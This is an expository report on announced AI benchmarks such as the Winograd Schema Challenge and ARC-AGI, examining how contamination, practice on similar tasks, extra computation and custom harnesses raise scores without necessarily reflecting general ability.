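# Announced AI capability challenges as targets for developers

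## How announced challenges work and what a score reflects

An announced challenge is a test of AI ability whose organisers publish the format and the pass mark before any system can pass it. Some organisers offer a prize. Examples are the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to; the three ARC-AGI benchmarks, sets of puzzles that ordinary people can solve; and FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics. Forecasters and journalists often use a result on such a test as a signpost, naming it in advance as evidence of how near general or transformative AI is. General AI (usually called "artificial general intelligence", or AGI) would match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and transformative AI would remake the economy.

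Organisers use these tests to direct research and to show observers how far AI has come. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop started in 2024, does both. In a founders' post, ARC Prize (2025) called itself "a North Star for AGI" and said it wanted to inspire progress by publicising tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. The stated goals of its 2026 competition include drawing more researchers to new ideas and speeding up the discovery of AGI. ARC Prize also describes its benchmarks as "a clear and objective measure of progress", and the foundation's paper on its newest benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says the official leaderboard is meant to help the public sense how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence.

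A test can direct research only if developers work on it, but this can spoil the measurement because some of that work raises the score without improving anything else. Observers see the score but not the work behind it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, repeat a common complaint that companies have an incentive to "benchmark maximize", or chase high scores that are useful for marketing but do not carry over to real use. In this report, targeting means anything a developer does to raise the score on a particular test, whether or not it helps elsewhere. Targeting need not be dishonest, since organizers who offer a prize openly invite it.

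### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In ARC-AGI-1, for example, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

If the test items, or close relatives of them, were in the data from which a model learned, a correct answer may only show that the model memorised it. Researchers call this contamination. The usual defence is a held-out set, a group of items that the organisers keep from developers. ARC Prize works with three levels of secrecy:

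- Anyone can download and study a public set, such as the 25 demonstration environments of ARC-AGI-3, which are small games without instructions.
- The organisers do not publish a semi-private set but do send it to companies' servers during testing, as ARC Prize does with 55 further ARC-AGI-3 environments.
- A fully private set goes only to a very few trusted partners, and ARC Prize reserves another 55 environments of this kind for its prize competition.

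The hidden test set is called "semi-private" because testing a commercial model requires sending the tasks to machines that belong to the model's maker. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some items may still leak over time. The foundation therefore releases a new benchmark version roughly every year. It also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, since a narrowing gap can mean that the hidden items have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them. Interpreting the gap requires knowing which set was harder to begin with, and the foundation's documents conflict on this for ARC-AGI-3. The April 2026 paper describes the public environments as materially easier than the private ones, while the testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

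Two more terms describe the conditions of a test. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while answering, through longer reasoning or many attempts, rather than during training. On one ARC-AGI-1 task, Chollet and colleagues counted 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at greater length. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it the task, stores its memory and passes on its answers. The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, for instance, lets a model carry forward notes it selects.

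### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than AI benchmarks. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) contains the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the auditing of British universities, and argued that the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less anyone can learn about a particular student from that degree.

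Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate the effects of selecting by a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what one wants) from the effects of intervening in the system the proxy measures. Both occur with AI tests, and they need different remedies.

Selection needs no gaming at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of drafting basketball players on height alone: tall players are better on average, but the tallest player is probably not the best. In the simplest model the score M is the sum of the ability that matters, G, and an unrelated error e:

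M = G + e

Whoever picks the system with the highest M picks partly for high G and partly for a lucky e. If G and e are independent and normally distributed, and e averages zero, the best estimate of G for a system with score M is

average + r × (M − average), where r = var(G) / (var(G) + var(e)).

When ability and error vary equally, r is one half, so a system that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points above average in ability. A company that trains twenty versions of a model and publishes the highest score will overstate that version's ability in the same way, even if nobody there has looked at the test.

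This effect is mild because higher scores still go with higher ability, but it can get much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model with other distributions of error and finds that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the distribution of the goal, then among the top scorers, higher scores go with *less* of what one wanted. A benchmark would come close to this case if luck moved most systems' scores by a point or two while a few developers found a shortcut worth forty points. The popular version of the law, that a measure always fails once it becomes a target, is therefore too strong. The damage depends on the size and distribution of the gap between score and goal.

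Manheim and Garrabrant add that selection can push a measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Their example is an instrument that reads wind speed correctly until the wind exceeds its design limits. Puzzle tests may have a similar limit. Skill at unfamiliar puzzles may correlate with general reasoning in people, most of whom have seen few such puzzles, but that gives little reason to expect the same correlation in a system that has practised on millions.

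That practice already changes the system, which is the other way the law applies. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests on which students' scores are correlated, and a teacher who then trains the students in test-taking itself. Scores may well rise on both tests, but the training has changed one of the traits that linked the two results, so the correlation between them is likely to be weaker than before. The students are not necessarily worse off, but the measure has lost some of its value.

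Prizes add an incentive. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, a designer makes a measure one of someone else's goals. That person then looks for a cause of the score that the designer had ignored or assumed was constant, and changes it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras. For a puzzle benchmark, the ignored cause might be the number of similar puzzles a system has practised on, which is close to zero for an ordinary person taking the test but can be as large as a developer chooses.

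A longer test reduces the error that comes from luck, which reduces the selection effect, but it doesn't correct for practice. If a developer has trained a model on this kind of puzzle, adding a thousand more of the same kind will only make the measurement of the inflated score more precise.

### Four sources of a higher score

When a new system beats an old one on an announced challenge, at least four things may have raised the score.

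Observers hope that a higher score reflects general ability, meaning that the system has become better at unfamiliar problems, including those on the test. If so, its scores on tests that nobody targeted should rise as well.

Training a system on the same kind of task can produce the same score. Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience, so a developer with unlimited training data can reach any level of skill without making the system better at learning something new. ARC Prize concludes from this that if a system has extensive task-specific knowledge that a human test-taker lacks, its performance measures how cleverly the developer encoded that knowledge.

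More computation per task also helps, since a system can check its work, try again, or compare many candidate answers. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots each score against its cost per task. An expensive success still counts, and its cost may fall, but two scores achieved at very different costs are not directly comparable. The testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, but that limit has not always held. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post, gives a cost of $26,000 for a single semi-private result.

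Finally, a developer can build a harness that suits the test, in which a person has worked out part of the strategy and written it into the software around the model. Such harnesses often use more computation as well. Chollet and colleagues verified a harness from the company Poetiq that made Gemini 3 Pro more accurate on ARC-AGI-2 and also raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 per task. A harness technique that counts as help with the test may be part of a model's general ability a year later. *ARC-AGI-3* cites chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as a technique that began as an outside addition to a language model and was later built into OpenAI's o1.

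An outsider can directly estimate how much the harness or the budget contributed to a score by running the same model in two harnesses or with two budgets. The contribution of training is much harder to check, because usually only the developer knows what went into it.

### Overfitting to the items and overfitting to the format

Overfitting means learning details of the training examples instead of principles that apply to new ones. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two forms.

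Task-specific overfitting occurs when someone builds an agent with knowledge of particular public environments and tests it on those environments. To show how little such a result means, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when someone builds an agent to play ARC-AGI-3 environments in general, either by training it on many synthetic lookalikes or by writing ARC-specific strategies into its harness. Such an agent may do well on ARC-AGI-3 environments it has never seen without being better at anything else.

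Keeping test items secret protects against task-specific overfitting, because developers cannot rehearse items they have not seen. It protects much less against domain-specific overfitting, because developers learn from the announcement what sort of task to expect and can imitate the public examples. Organisers can make the hidden items differ from the public ones, as ARC Prize says it did for ARC-AGI-3, but they cannot announce a challenge without revealing its format.

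The underlying idea comes from Chollet's 2019 work, which distinguished system-centric from developer-aware generalization. System-centric generalization is a system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered. A chess program shows it when it plays well from a new position, even though its programmers knew chess thoroughly and built the program around the rules. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered, such as a game invented after the program is finished. Only developer-aware generalization rules out the possibility that the developers solved the problem in advance and built the solution into the system.

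ARC Prize says that its official leaderboard represents developer-aware generalization because it concentrates on general-purpose systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. It compares them to a person who walks into the testing centre for the first time. But a developer who has read the announcement already knows the domain, and the foundation has no direct way to see what a company trained on. As one indirect safeguard, ARC Prize accepts commercial models for its verified leaderboard only from companies with gross revenue above $10 million a month, reasoning that paying customers create pressure against overfitting to a benchmark. This rule excludes a system that can only solve ARC puzzles, but meeting it is weak evidence that a widely useful model was not also trained on a great many of them.

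### The case for announcing a test in advance

An organiser could avoid much of this by not announcing the test until the systems were finished. The best reason to announce it earlier is that nobody can then move the pass mark after seeing the result. If people choose the test afterwards, a company can report whichever of fifty benchmarks its model did best on, a sceptic can look for one it failed, and either choice is easy to defend in hindsight. An early announcement also commits the audience, because anyone who accepted the test as a good indicator of progress when every system was failing it should explain why if they dismiss it once a system passes.

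ARC Prize has published marks of this kind. The grand prize in its 2024 and 2025 competitions required a score of 85%. The ARC-AGI-3 paper defined success before any system had come near it. An AI system beats the benchmark when, averaged across all the private environments, it matches or exceeds human efficiency, counted in moves, on its first encounter with each one.

A target score is only as definite as the conditions for reaching it. Scoring 85% within a set budget is a different achievement from scoring 85% at any cost, so ARC Prize limits outside submissions to 12 hours of running time and $10,000 in running costs. The April 2026 paper said that official ARC-AGI-3 scores would use no harness, but the current testing policy provides for two, with separate results for each. The definition of beating the benchmark does not specify which of the two would count.

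## The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether a program has common sense. At a prize contest in 2016, no program did much better than guessing. By November 2019 a language model had scored 90%, and some of the challenge's organisers later published a paper on its defeat. It is therefore possible to compare what they expected a pass to show with what they concluded after a system passed.

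### Levesque's proposal

Levesque wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. He named his test after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of why councils refuse permits.

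A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, which change what a pronoun refers to. The first sentence of the best-known pair is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. People answer "the trophy" because they know that an object doesn't fit in a container when it is bigger than the space inside. When "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase.

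The pairing blocks many shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times and be right once. Any other rule that ignores the changed word will also get exactly one of the two sentences right. The organisers planned to use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such rules would average 50%, while people would score close to 100%.

Levesque also excluded pairs that a program could solve by word association. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racecar that zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. "Racecar" and "fast" often occur together, so a program could answer without understanding the scene. The expanded proposal of 2012 called suitable questions "Google-proof". It predicted that "having access to a large corpus of English text would likely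 not help much" (quoted in *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), but the systems that eventually passed had learned from such a corpus.

Isaak, who entered the 2016 contest, and Michael report Levesque's view that anything able to answer a series of these questions is probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people".

Others doubted this from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Ernest Davis, the New York University computer scientist who wrote most of the schemas. Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding, because a prize would attract engineers to one narrow kind of sentence. In 2013 several researchers suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers. The organisers decided against requiring explanations because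 they had no clear way to mark them.

### The prize contest of 2016

In *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, Charles Ortiz, a researcher at the speech-recognition company Nuance, told IEEE Spectrum that the contest grew out of a meeting in Cyprus of researchers who study common sense. They wanted a challenge problem for measuring AI progress, as other branches of AI already had. Nuance funded the contest.

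The *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* offered $25,000 to the first team to score 90% in each of two rounds of at least 60 questions. The organisers' report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, adds that a winner also had to come within 5% of human performance. The top three programs that scored above 65% in the first round could win prizes of up to $1,000.

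Only the second round used Winograd schemas. The first used ambiguous pronouns from existing texts, many of them children's books, because good schemas were hard to write; Davis could produce about three an hour. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016) reports that the organisers tried out their material on 21 people, whose answers matched the intended ones 91% of the time. The organisers then kept the questions people agreed on most reliably.

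Four teams entered six systems in the contest, held at an AI conference in New York in July 2016. Two systems from the University of Science and Technology of China had the best score, 58.33%, after the organisers corrected punctuation in the input files. Before the correction, no entry had scored above 48.33%. No system qualified for the second round, so the contest never tested a program on an actual Winograd schema.

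Kocijan and colleagues recount that most of the other entrants had built in only the knowledge that the published examples required, and that their systems did no better than chance on new questions. The held-out questions had exposed this, the simplest kind of targeting. The organisers offered the contest again for 2018, but it never ran a second time. Nuance ended its sponsorship, and the prize is no longer on offer, according to the organisers' website, Commonsense Reasoning.

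### From guessing to 90%

Language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text, did better. One simple method is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the sentence to which the model assigns a higher probability. Developers could also fine-tune a model by training it further on questions of the same kind.

An early source of such questions was the Definite Pronoun Resolution dataset (DPR), a set of 1,886 problems written by 30 undergraduates. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) introduced a much larger one, WinoGrande. The table shows scores on the standard set of 273 Winograd sentences. Kocijan and colleagues collected most of these scores. BERT is a language model from Google, RoBERTa is from Facebook, and the GPT models are from OpenAI.

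| Year | System | Extra training on similar questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web search | None | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Custom language models | None | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | None | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT | DPR and altered Wikipedia text | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | DPR | 83.1% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | None | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% in one study of these sentences and 96.5% in another.

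The two RoBERTa rows are the most useful to compare because the model and the test are the same, so the seven-point difference comes from the training data. Six DPR training questions reappear in the standard test set in nearly the same form. But memorised questions cannot explain the whole rise in scores, because in June 2019 a RoBERTa system scored 89.0% on a version of the challenge whose test questions came from an unpublished collection.

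### Building WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that models were exploiting patterns the question writers had left by accident, so they set out to build a larger collection without those patterns. They paid online workers $0.40 for each pair of sentences they wrote. To vary the topics, they had each worker take a word from a random how-to article. Three other workers then checked each question, and about 53,000 of the 77,000 questions passed.

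The researchers then filtered out easy items with an algorithm called AFLITE:

1. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discarded those. With the resulting model they turned each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. They trained 64 simple classifiers to predict the answer from the embedding alone. Each classifier learned from a random 10,000 questions and then predicted the rest.
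3. For every question they worked out how often the classifiers that had not trained on it were right. They removed the 500 most predictable questions, provided that the classifiers had got them right at least 75% of the time.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 until fewer than 500 questions qualified for removal.

A classifier this simple cannot reason about trophies and suitcases, so if it predicts the answer, it is probably relying on some regularity in the wording. In one pair that the filter caught, William can climb only beginners' walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is weak in one version and strong in the other. A program can solve both by matching "weak" to the unfavourable description and "strong" to the favourable one.

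The filter left 12,282 questions. People got 94.0% of the test portion right, and RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, most of which the filter had rejected. RoBERTa trained only on DPR had scored 83.1% on the original challenge, but it got 58.9% on the new questions. The DPR training hardly helped with them, even though their format was nearly the same.

Some evidence suggests that training on WinoGrande taught RoBERTa more than the format. It also raised the model's score from 86.4% to 90.6% on COPA, a test in which the system picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. Sakaguchi and colleagues thought that the model might have gained common-sense knowledge, or that both tests might contain the same kinds of accidental clue.

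One drawback of the filtering was that it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%, and also found questions that break Levesque's rules, including one about square tablecloths that contains its own answer. WinoGrande did not stay hard for long either. By 2021 a system called UNICORN, fine-tuned on WinoGrande and several other common-sense datasets, had reached about 91%.

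### The re-evaluation by Elazar and colleagues

Elazar and colleagues retrained the RoBERTa model that had passed the challenge and tested it under stricter conditions. First they gave credit only when the model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. RoBERTa fell from 89.71% to 79.41% on the original challenge. The change in scoring could explain most of this drop, since a model that gets each sentence right 89.71% of the time, with independent errors, would get both right in about 80% of pairs.

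Next the researchers removed information that a person would need. In one version the model saw only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large", and still had to choose between the two nouns. It got 64.88% of single sentences right and scored 33.88% on pairs. In the other version, which deleted only the two nouns from the sentence, it scored 40.35% on pairs. The original challenge therefore contained clues that had nothing to do with understanding the scene. WinoGrande contained fewer, and the model got about 53% of its single sentences right in both versions. Still, such clues can't fully explain a score of 90% on whole sentences when a model gets only 65% from fragments.

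The last experiment tested models without fine-tuning, to find out what they had learned from general text. The researchers replaced the pronoun with the correct noun and hid the word that differs between the twins. The model had to complete "the trophy is too ..." with "large" or "small", and do the same for the suitcase. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the two best models got entirely right.

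| Model without fine-tuning | Original challenge | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| RoBERTa-large | 47.83% | 12.50% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 57.61% | 20.83% |

A model that prefers one word whichever noun it sees gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it can score below 25% on whole pairs. ALBERT's scores on single sentences and on whole pairs imply that it did this on about three quarters of the WinoGrande pairs.

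Elazar and colleagues conclude that the models perform at chance level and that the apparent progress came mostly from fine-tuning. Their WinoGrande results support this, but their results on the original challenge do not. Elazar and colleagues discount the original challenge because it contains accidental clues. But WinoGrande is also biased, because its makers used RoBERTa to remove questions that such models answer easily. Elazar and colleagues also acknowledge that WinoGrande's sentences are less natural.

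RoBERTa's scores on single sentences of the original challenge give a more moderate estimate. The model scored 73.91% without fine-tuning and 89.71% with it. The two question formats differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that general training accounted for more than half of the model's improvement over guessing and fine-tuning on similar questions accounted for the rest.

### The organisers' verdict

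The first author, Vid Kocijan, built the BERT system in the table above when he was a graduate student. His co-authors include Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who wrote the expanded proposal with Levesque, and Gary Marcus, who helped to develop the contest. They write that the challenge was meant to be easy for people, easy to mark and an adequate test of common-sense reasoning, but that it achieved only the first two aims. They say that Hofstadter and the other early doubters were right.

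They trace the mistake to the organisers' assumption that a machine would have to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to, as people seem to. A person who knows how containers work can also use that knowledge to pack a van or follow a film in which someone packs one, but a system trained on pronoun questions may be able to use what it has learned only to answer such questions. A few hundred short sentences also cover little of what people know. The schemas hardly touch on crafts or farming, for example.

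Their best evidence that passing the challenge meant less than they had hoped is that, as of 2022, systems that chose the right noun generally could not pick out the right explanation for it from correct and incorrect ones written by other researchers. Much of their other evidence is weaker. They list errors made by speech transcription, vision and robotic systems, but those systems had not passed the challenge, so their errors are little evidence about the systems that had.

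### Was the test wrong or only early?

A defender of the challenge can reply that general-purpose models soon handled these sentences without special training. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without fine-tuning. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples. Practice on tens of thousands of similar questions cannot explain these results. Kocijan and colleagues themselves note that the analysis by Elazar and colleagues does not cover models of this kind, and they think large language models would likely solve schemas on subjects missing from the collection. On this view, models passed the challenge in 2019, a few years before they had the ability it was meant to test.

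Contamination makes the later scores harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues point out that GPT-3's training text included some of the Winograd questions. Researchers usually report WinoGrande results on the validation questions, which have been available since 2019, because the answers to the test questions are not public. The later scores may therefore partly reflect memorization, though nobody has shown that they mostly do.

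Even if the later scores are sound, they don't show that a pass meant what it was originally taken to mean. UNICORN scored 91% in 2021 and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023, so the score alone would rank UNICORN higher, although GPT-4 could do far more outside the test. A score of 90% from a model with no practice on such questions would have been reasonable evidence of the ability Levesque had in mind. The contest rules required potential winners to describe their algorithms and knowledge sources, but did not forbid practice on similar questions. If the test only signalled the ability too early, a forecaster who relied on it would still have got the date wrong.

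## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1

François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in November 2019, at about the time a language model reached 90% on the Winograd sentences. Practice on similar questions had helped that model pass, and Chollet wanted a test on which practice would not help. For five years no system came near the 85% pass mark that the organisers eventually set. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its unreleased model o3 had scored 87.5%. Researchers have argued since about how much of that score came from practice on ARC puzzles and how much from the computation OpenAI used on the test.

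### Why practice was not supposed to help

The benchmark has 1,000 coloured-grid tasks. Each typically includes three demonstration pairs, from which the solver infers the rule. Grids can be up to 30 by 30, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes resistance to advance preparation as the benchmark's defining feature. Each task has its own logic, so remembering one answer does not help with another, and three examples are too few for a program to learn the rule statistically. General knowledge should not help either, because the tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple counting, and the difference between inside and outside, which children typically have before age four. *On the Measure of Intelligence*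 (Chollet, 2019) also assumed that neither the system nor its developer would know anything about the evaluation tasks beforehand.

People find the puzzles fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks. Researchers at New York University gave each public evaluation task to ten online workers, and for 99% of the tasks at least one of the ten found the answer.

The format was always public, though, so developers could practise on similar tasks. Chollet released 400 easier tasks for training and 400 harder ones for checking programs. The organisers keep back 200 more, half of them private and half semi-private.

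### The contests from 2020 to 2024

The first contest ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and drew 913 teams. The winner, who competed as "icecuber", scored about 20% on the private set with a library of hand-written grid operations. The program tried combinations of these operations until it found some that reproduced the demonstration pairs, then applied them to the new grid. No entry that relied on deep learning scored above 1%, and OpenAI's GPT-3 solved none of the public evaluation tasks. The Swiss laboratory Lab42 ran two more contests in 2022 and 2023, which raised the best score to 33%.

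Chollet and colleagues attributed this slow rise to a lack of progress towards AGI, at a time when language models were improving quickly on other tests. But their own report gives a reason for caution about that explanation, because the entries to the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the private tasks, counting every task that at least one team got right, and the teams that solved them had all used some kind of brute-force search. A single program would have struggled to match that figure, because it would have had to choose among many teams' answers. Still, brute-force search, which is not generally considered intelligent, could solve nearly half of the private tasks, and Chollet and colleagues concede that those tasks carried no useful signal about AGI.

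The 2024 contest, the first under the name ARC Prize, offered a $600,000 grand prize for scoring 85% on the private set. Programs had to run within 12 hours on one graphics processor without internet access, and winners had to publish their code. The contest attracted 1,430 teams. MindsAI scored 55.5% but kept its code private, so the ARChitects took first place with 53.5%. Nobody won the grand prize. ARC Prize later reported that combining the answers of a large number of contest entries could score 81% on the same private tasks.

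The contests also revealed some information about those tasks. All four used the same 100 tasks, and by the end of 2024 the organisers had reported about 10,000 scores to contestants. A team that changes its program and sees its score rise has learned a little about what the hidden set contains.

### Test-time training

MindsAI and the ARChitects both used test-time training, in which a program goes on training a language model during the test, on the very puzzle it has to solve. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, describe how their version works:

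1. The program takes one of the puzzle's demonstration pairs and turns it into a practice question, with the other pairs as examples. It does the same with each pair in turn.
2. It makes more practice questions by flipping and rotating the grids, swapping colours and reordering the examples, up to a limit of 250.
3. It trains a small set of additional weights on these questions. The original model stays unchanged, and each new puzzle gets its own set of weights.
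4. It solves the real question in several flipped and rotated versions, turns the answers back, and submits the two that occur most often.

This raised a small model's accuracy from 5% to 29% on 80 public evaluation tasks. The trained model lost more than half its accuracy without the flips, rotations and colour swaps. A larger model with 8 billion parameters reached 53.0% on all 400 public evaluation tasks.

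Learning a rule from three examples is close to what Chollet wanted to test, but these programs had prior training. Akyürek and colleagues had first trained their model on artificial ARC-like puzzles, and one collection available to contestants held 400,000 of them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who helped to create a related benchmark, was surprised and a bit disappointed that such methods did so well. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), she points out that a solver was supposed to need little or no training on the domain, only a few examples per task, and modest computation, whereas the winning methods relied on large amounts of all three.

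There is some evidence that the technique is useful outside ARC. Akyürek and colleagues also tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and reasoning tasks, where it raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%, a much smaller gain than on ARC.

### The test of December 2024

OpenAI took a different approach, training models to reason at length before they answer. The first of these, o1-preview, scored 18% on the semi-private set in September 2024, compared with 5% for the older GPT-4o. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) warned that a single score no longer describes such a system, because the score depends on how much computation the tester allows. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had shown this dependence on ARC tasks. He had GPT-4o write up to 2,048 candidate programs per task and kept those that reproduced the demonstrations. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant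 amount each time he doubled the number of programs, and his entry scored 43%.

ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, which it now calls o3-preview, on the 100 semi-private tasks at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose. A sample is one independent attempt at a task. The costs come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize has since recalculated them at $80 per million tokens, the rate for a later OpenAI model.

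| Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,680 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $456,000 |

The second run used about 170 times as many tokens as the first and scored 11.8 points higher. Multiplying by 170 is the same as doubling about 7.4 times, so the return on extra computation was

11.8 points / 7.4 doublings ≈ 1.6 points per doubling.

This estimate comes from two runs on 100 tasks. If the larger run had missed five more tasks, the return would have been about 0.9 points.

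The model used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so the extra money paid for more attempts, not longer reasoning. As Mitchell understands the procedure, OpenAI submitted the most common answer. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it cannot help on a task where the model usually gives the same wrong answer, so each further doubling would not necessarily have added another 1.6 points.

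Repeated sampling also explains little of the improvement over o1-preview. At 1.6 points per doubling, getting from 18% to 75.7% would take 36 doublings. Most of the difference must have come from the model itself, including what it had learned in training and how long it reasoned in each attempt.

The result did not win the prize because contest entries had to run offline on the private set, which is impossible for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers. The cheaper run met the $10,000 limit of the separate public leaderboard and took first place on it. The expensive run passed the 85% mark but cost $4,560 per task, compared with the roughly $5 per task that ARC Prize had paid people.

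Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also wrote that passing ARC-AGI does not mean achieving AGI, since o3 still failed some very easy tasks. A few weeks earlier, he and his colleagues had cited low scores on the benchmark as evidence that progress towards AGI had stalled. The two positions are compatible if an AGI would have to pass the test but other systems could pass it too. In that case, a pass is much less informative about AGI than a failure. The organisers, however, misjudged how close a pass was. Their contest report had called the unclaimed prize strong evidence that no solution existed yet.

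### The dispute over training data

ARC Prize labelled the model "tuned" on its chart. It explained in a note that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set (300 of the 400 tasks) and had shared no further details. ARC Prize added that it had not tested a version without this training, so it did not know how much of the performance was due to ARC data.

Some readers took "tuned" to mean that OpenAI had made a special copy of o3 for the test. An OpenAI employee replied that the model was fully general. He said that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of its training data and that OpenAI had done no additional training on ARC at the end.

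Chollet saw nothing improper in this. He said a public training set exists so developers can adapt their systems to the domain, and that as far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ARC tasks to raise the score. The rules support him, since the organisers describe the 400 tasks as a way to demonstrate the format and let systems learn core knowledge. The contest entrants had also trained on far more puzzles than OpenAI said it had.

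Chollet and colleagues count an entry as overfitted if its public and semi-private scores differ by more than 10 points. The entry from Akyürek and colleagues failed this check, scoring 62.8% on the public evaluation set and 47.5% on the semi-private one. o3-preview passed in both runs, scoring 82.8% and 91.5% on the public evaluation tasks, 7 and 4 points above its semi-private results. Memorised public answers therefore do not explain its score. The check cannot detect practice with the format, which would raise both scores.

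Even if training on the public tasks is legitimate, it can make the result harder to interpret. OpenAI deliberately trained o3-preview on ARC tasks, but nobody has reported such training for GPT-4o, which complicates comparisons between the two. OpenAI also has not said how it used the 300 tasks. If the model merely read them among trillions of other words, it probably gained little. If OpenAI used them for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from its successes, they could have taught it much more about how ARC puzzles work.

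### The o3 that customers received

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and said that it had not directly trained this version on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize tested it on the same semi-private set and reported in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) that it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At both settings it scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor released a month earlier.

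It is tempting to treat the fall from 75.7% to 53% as the value of training on ARC tasks. But the two versions also differed in other ways:

- OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, and that it could process images as well as text.
- The released version had less computation available. OpenAI said that customers could not get the amount behind the preview runs.
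- OpenAI had tuned the released version for chat and other products, which can strengthen some skills and weaken others.
- At medium effort the model returned only 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven as wrong.

Only the effect of the missing answers has a known limit. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, still leaving a gap of almost 16 points. Any combination of the other differences could explain that gap. The released o3's training also complicates the comparison, because ARC puzzles are widespread on the internet and ARC Prize thinks some indirect exposure is likely.

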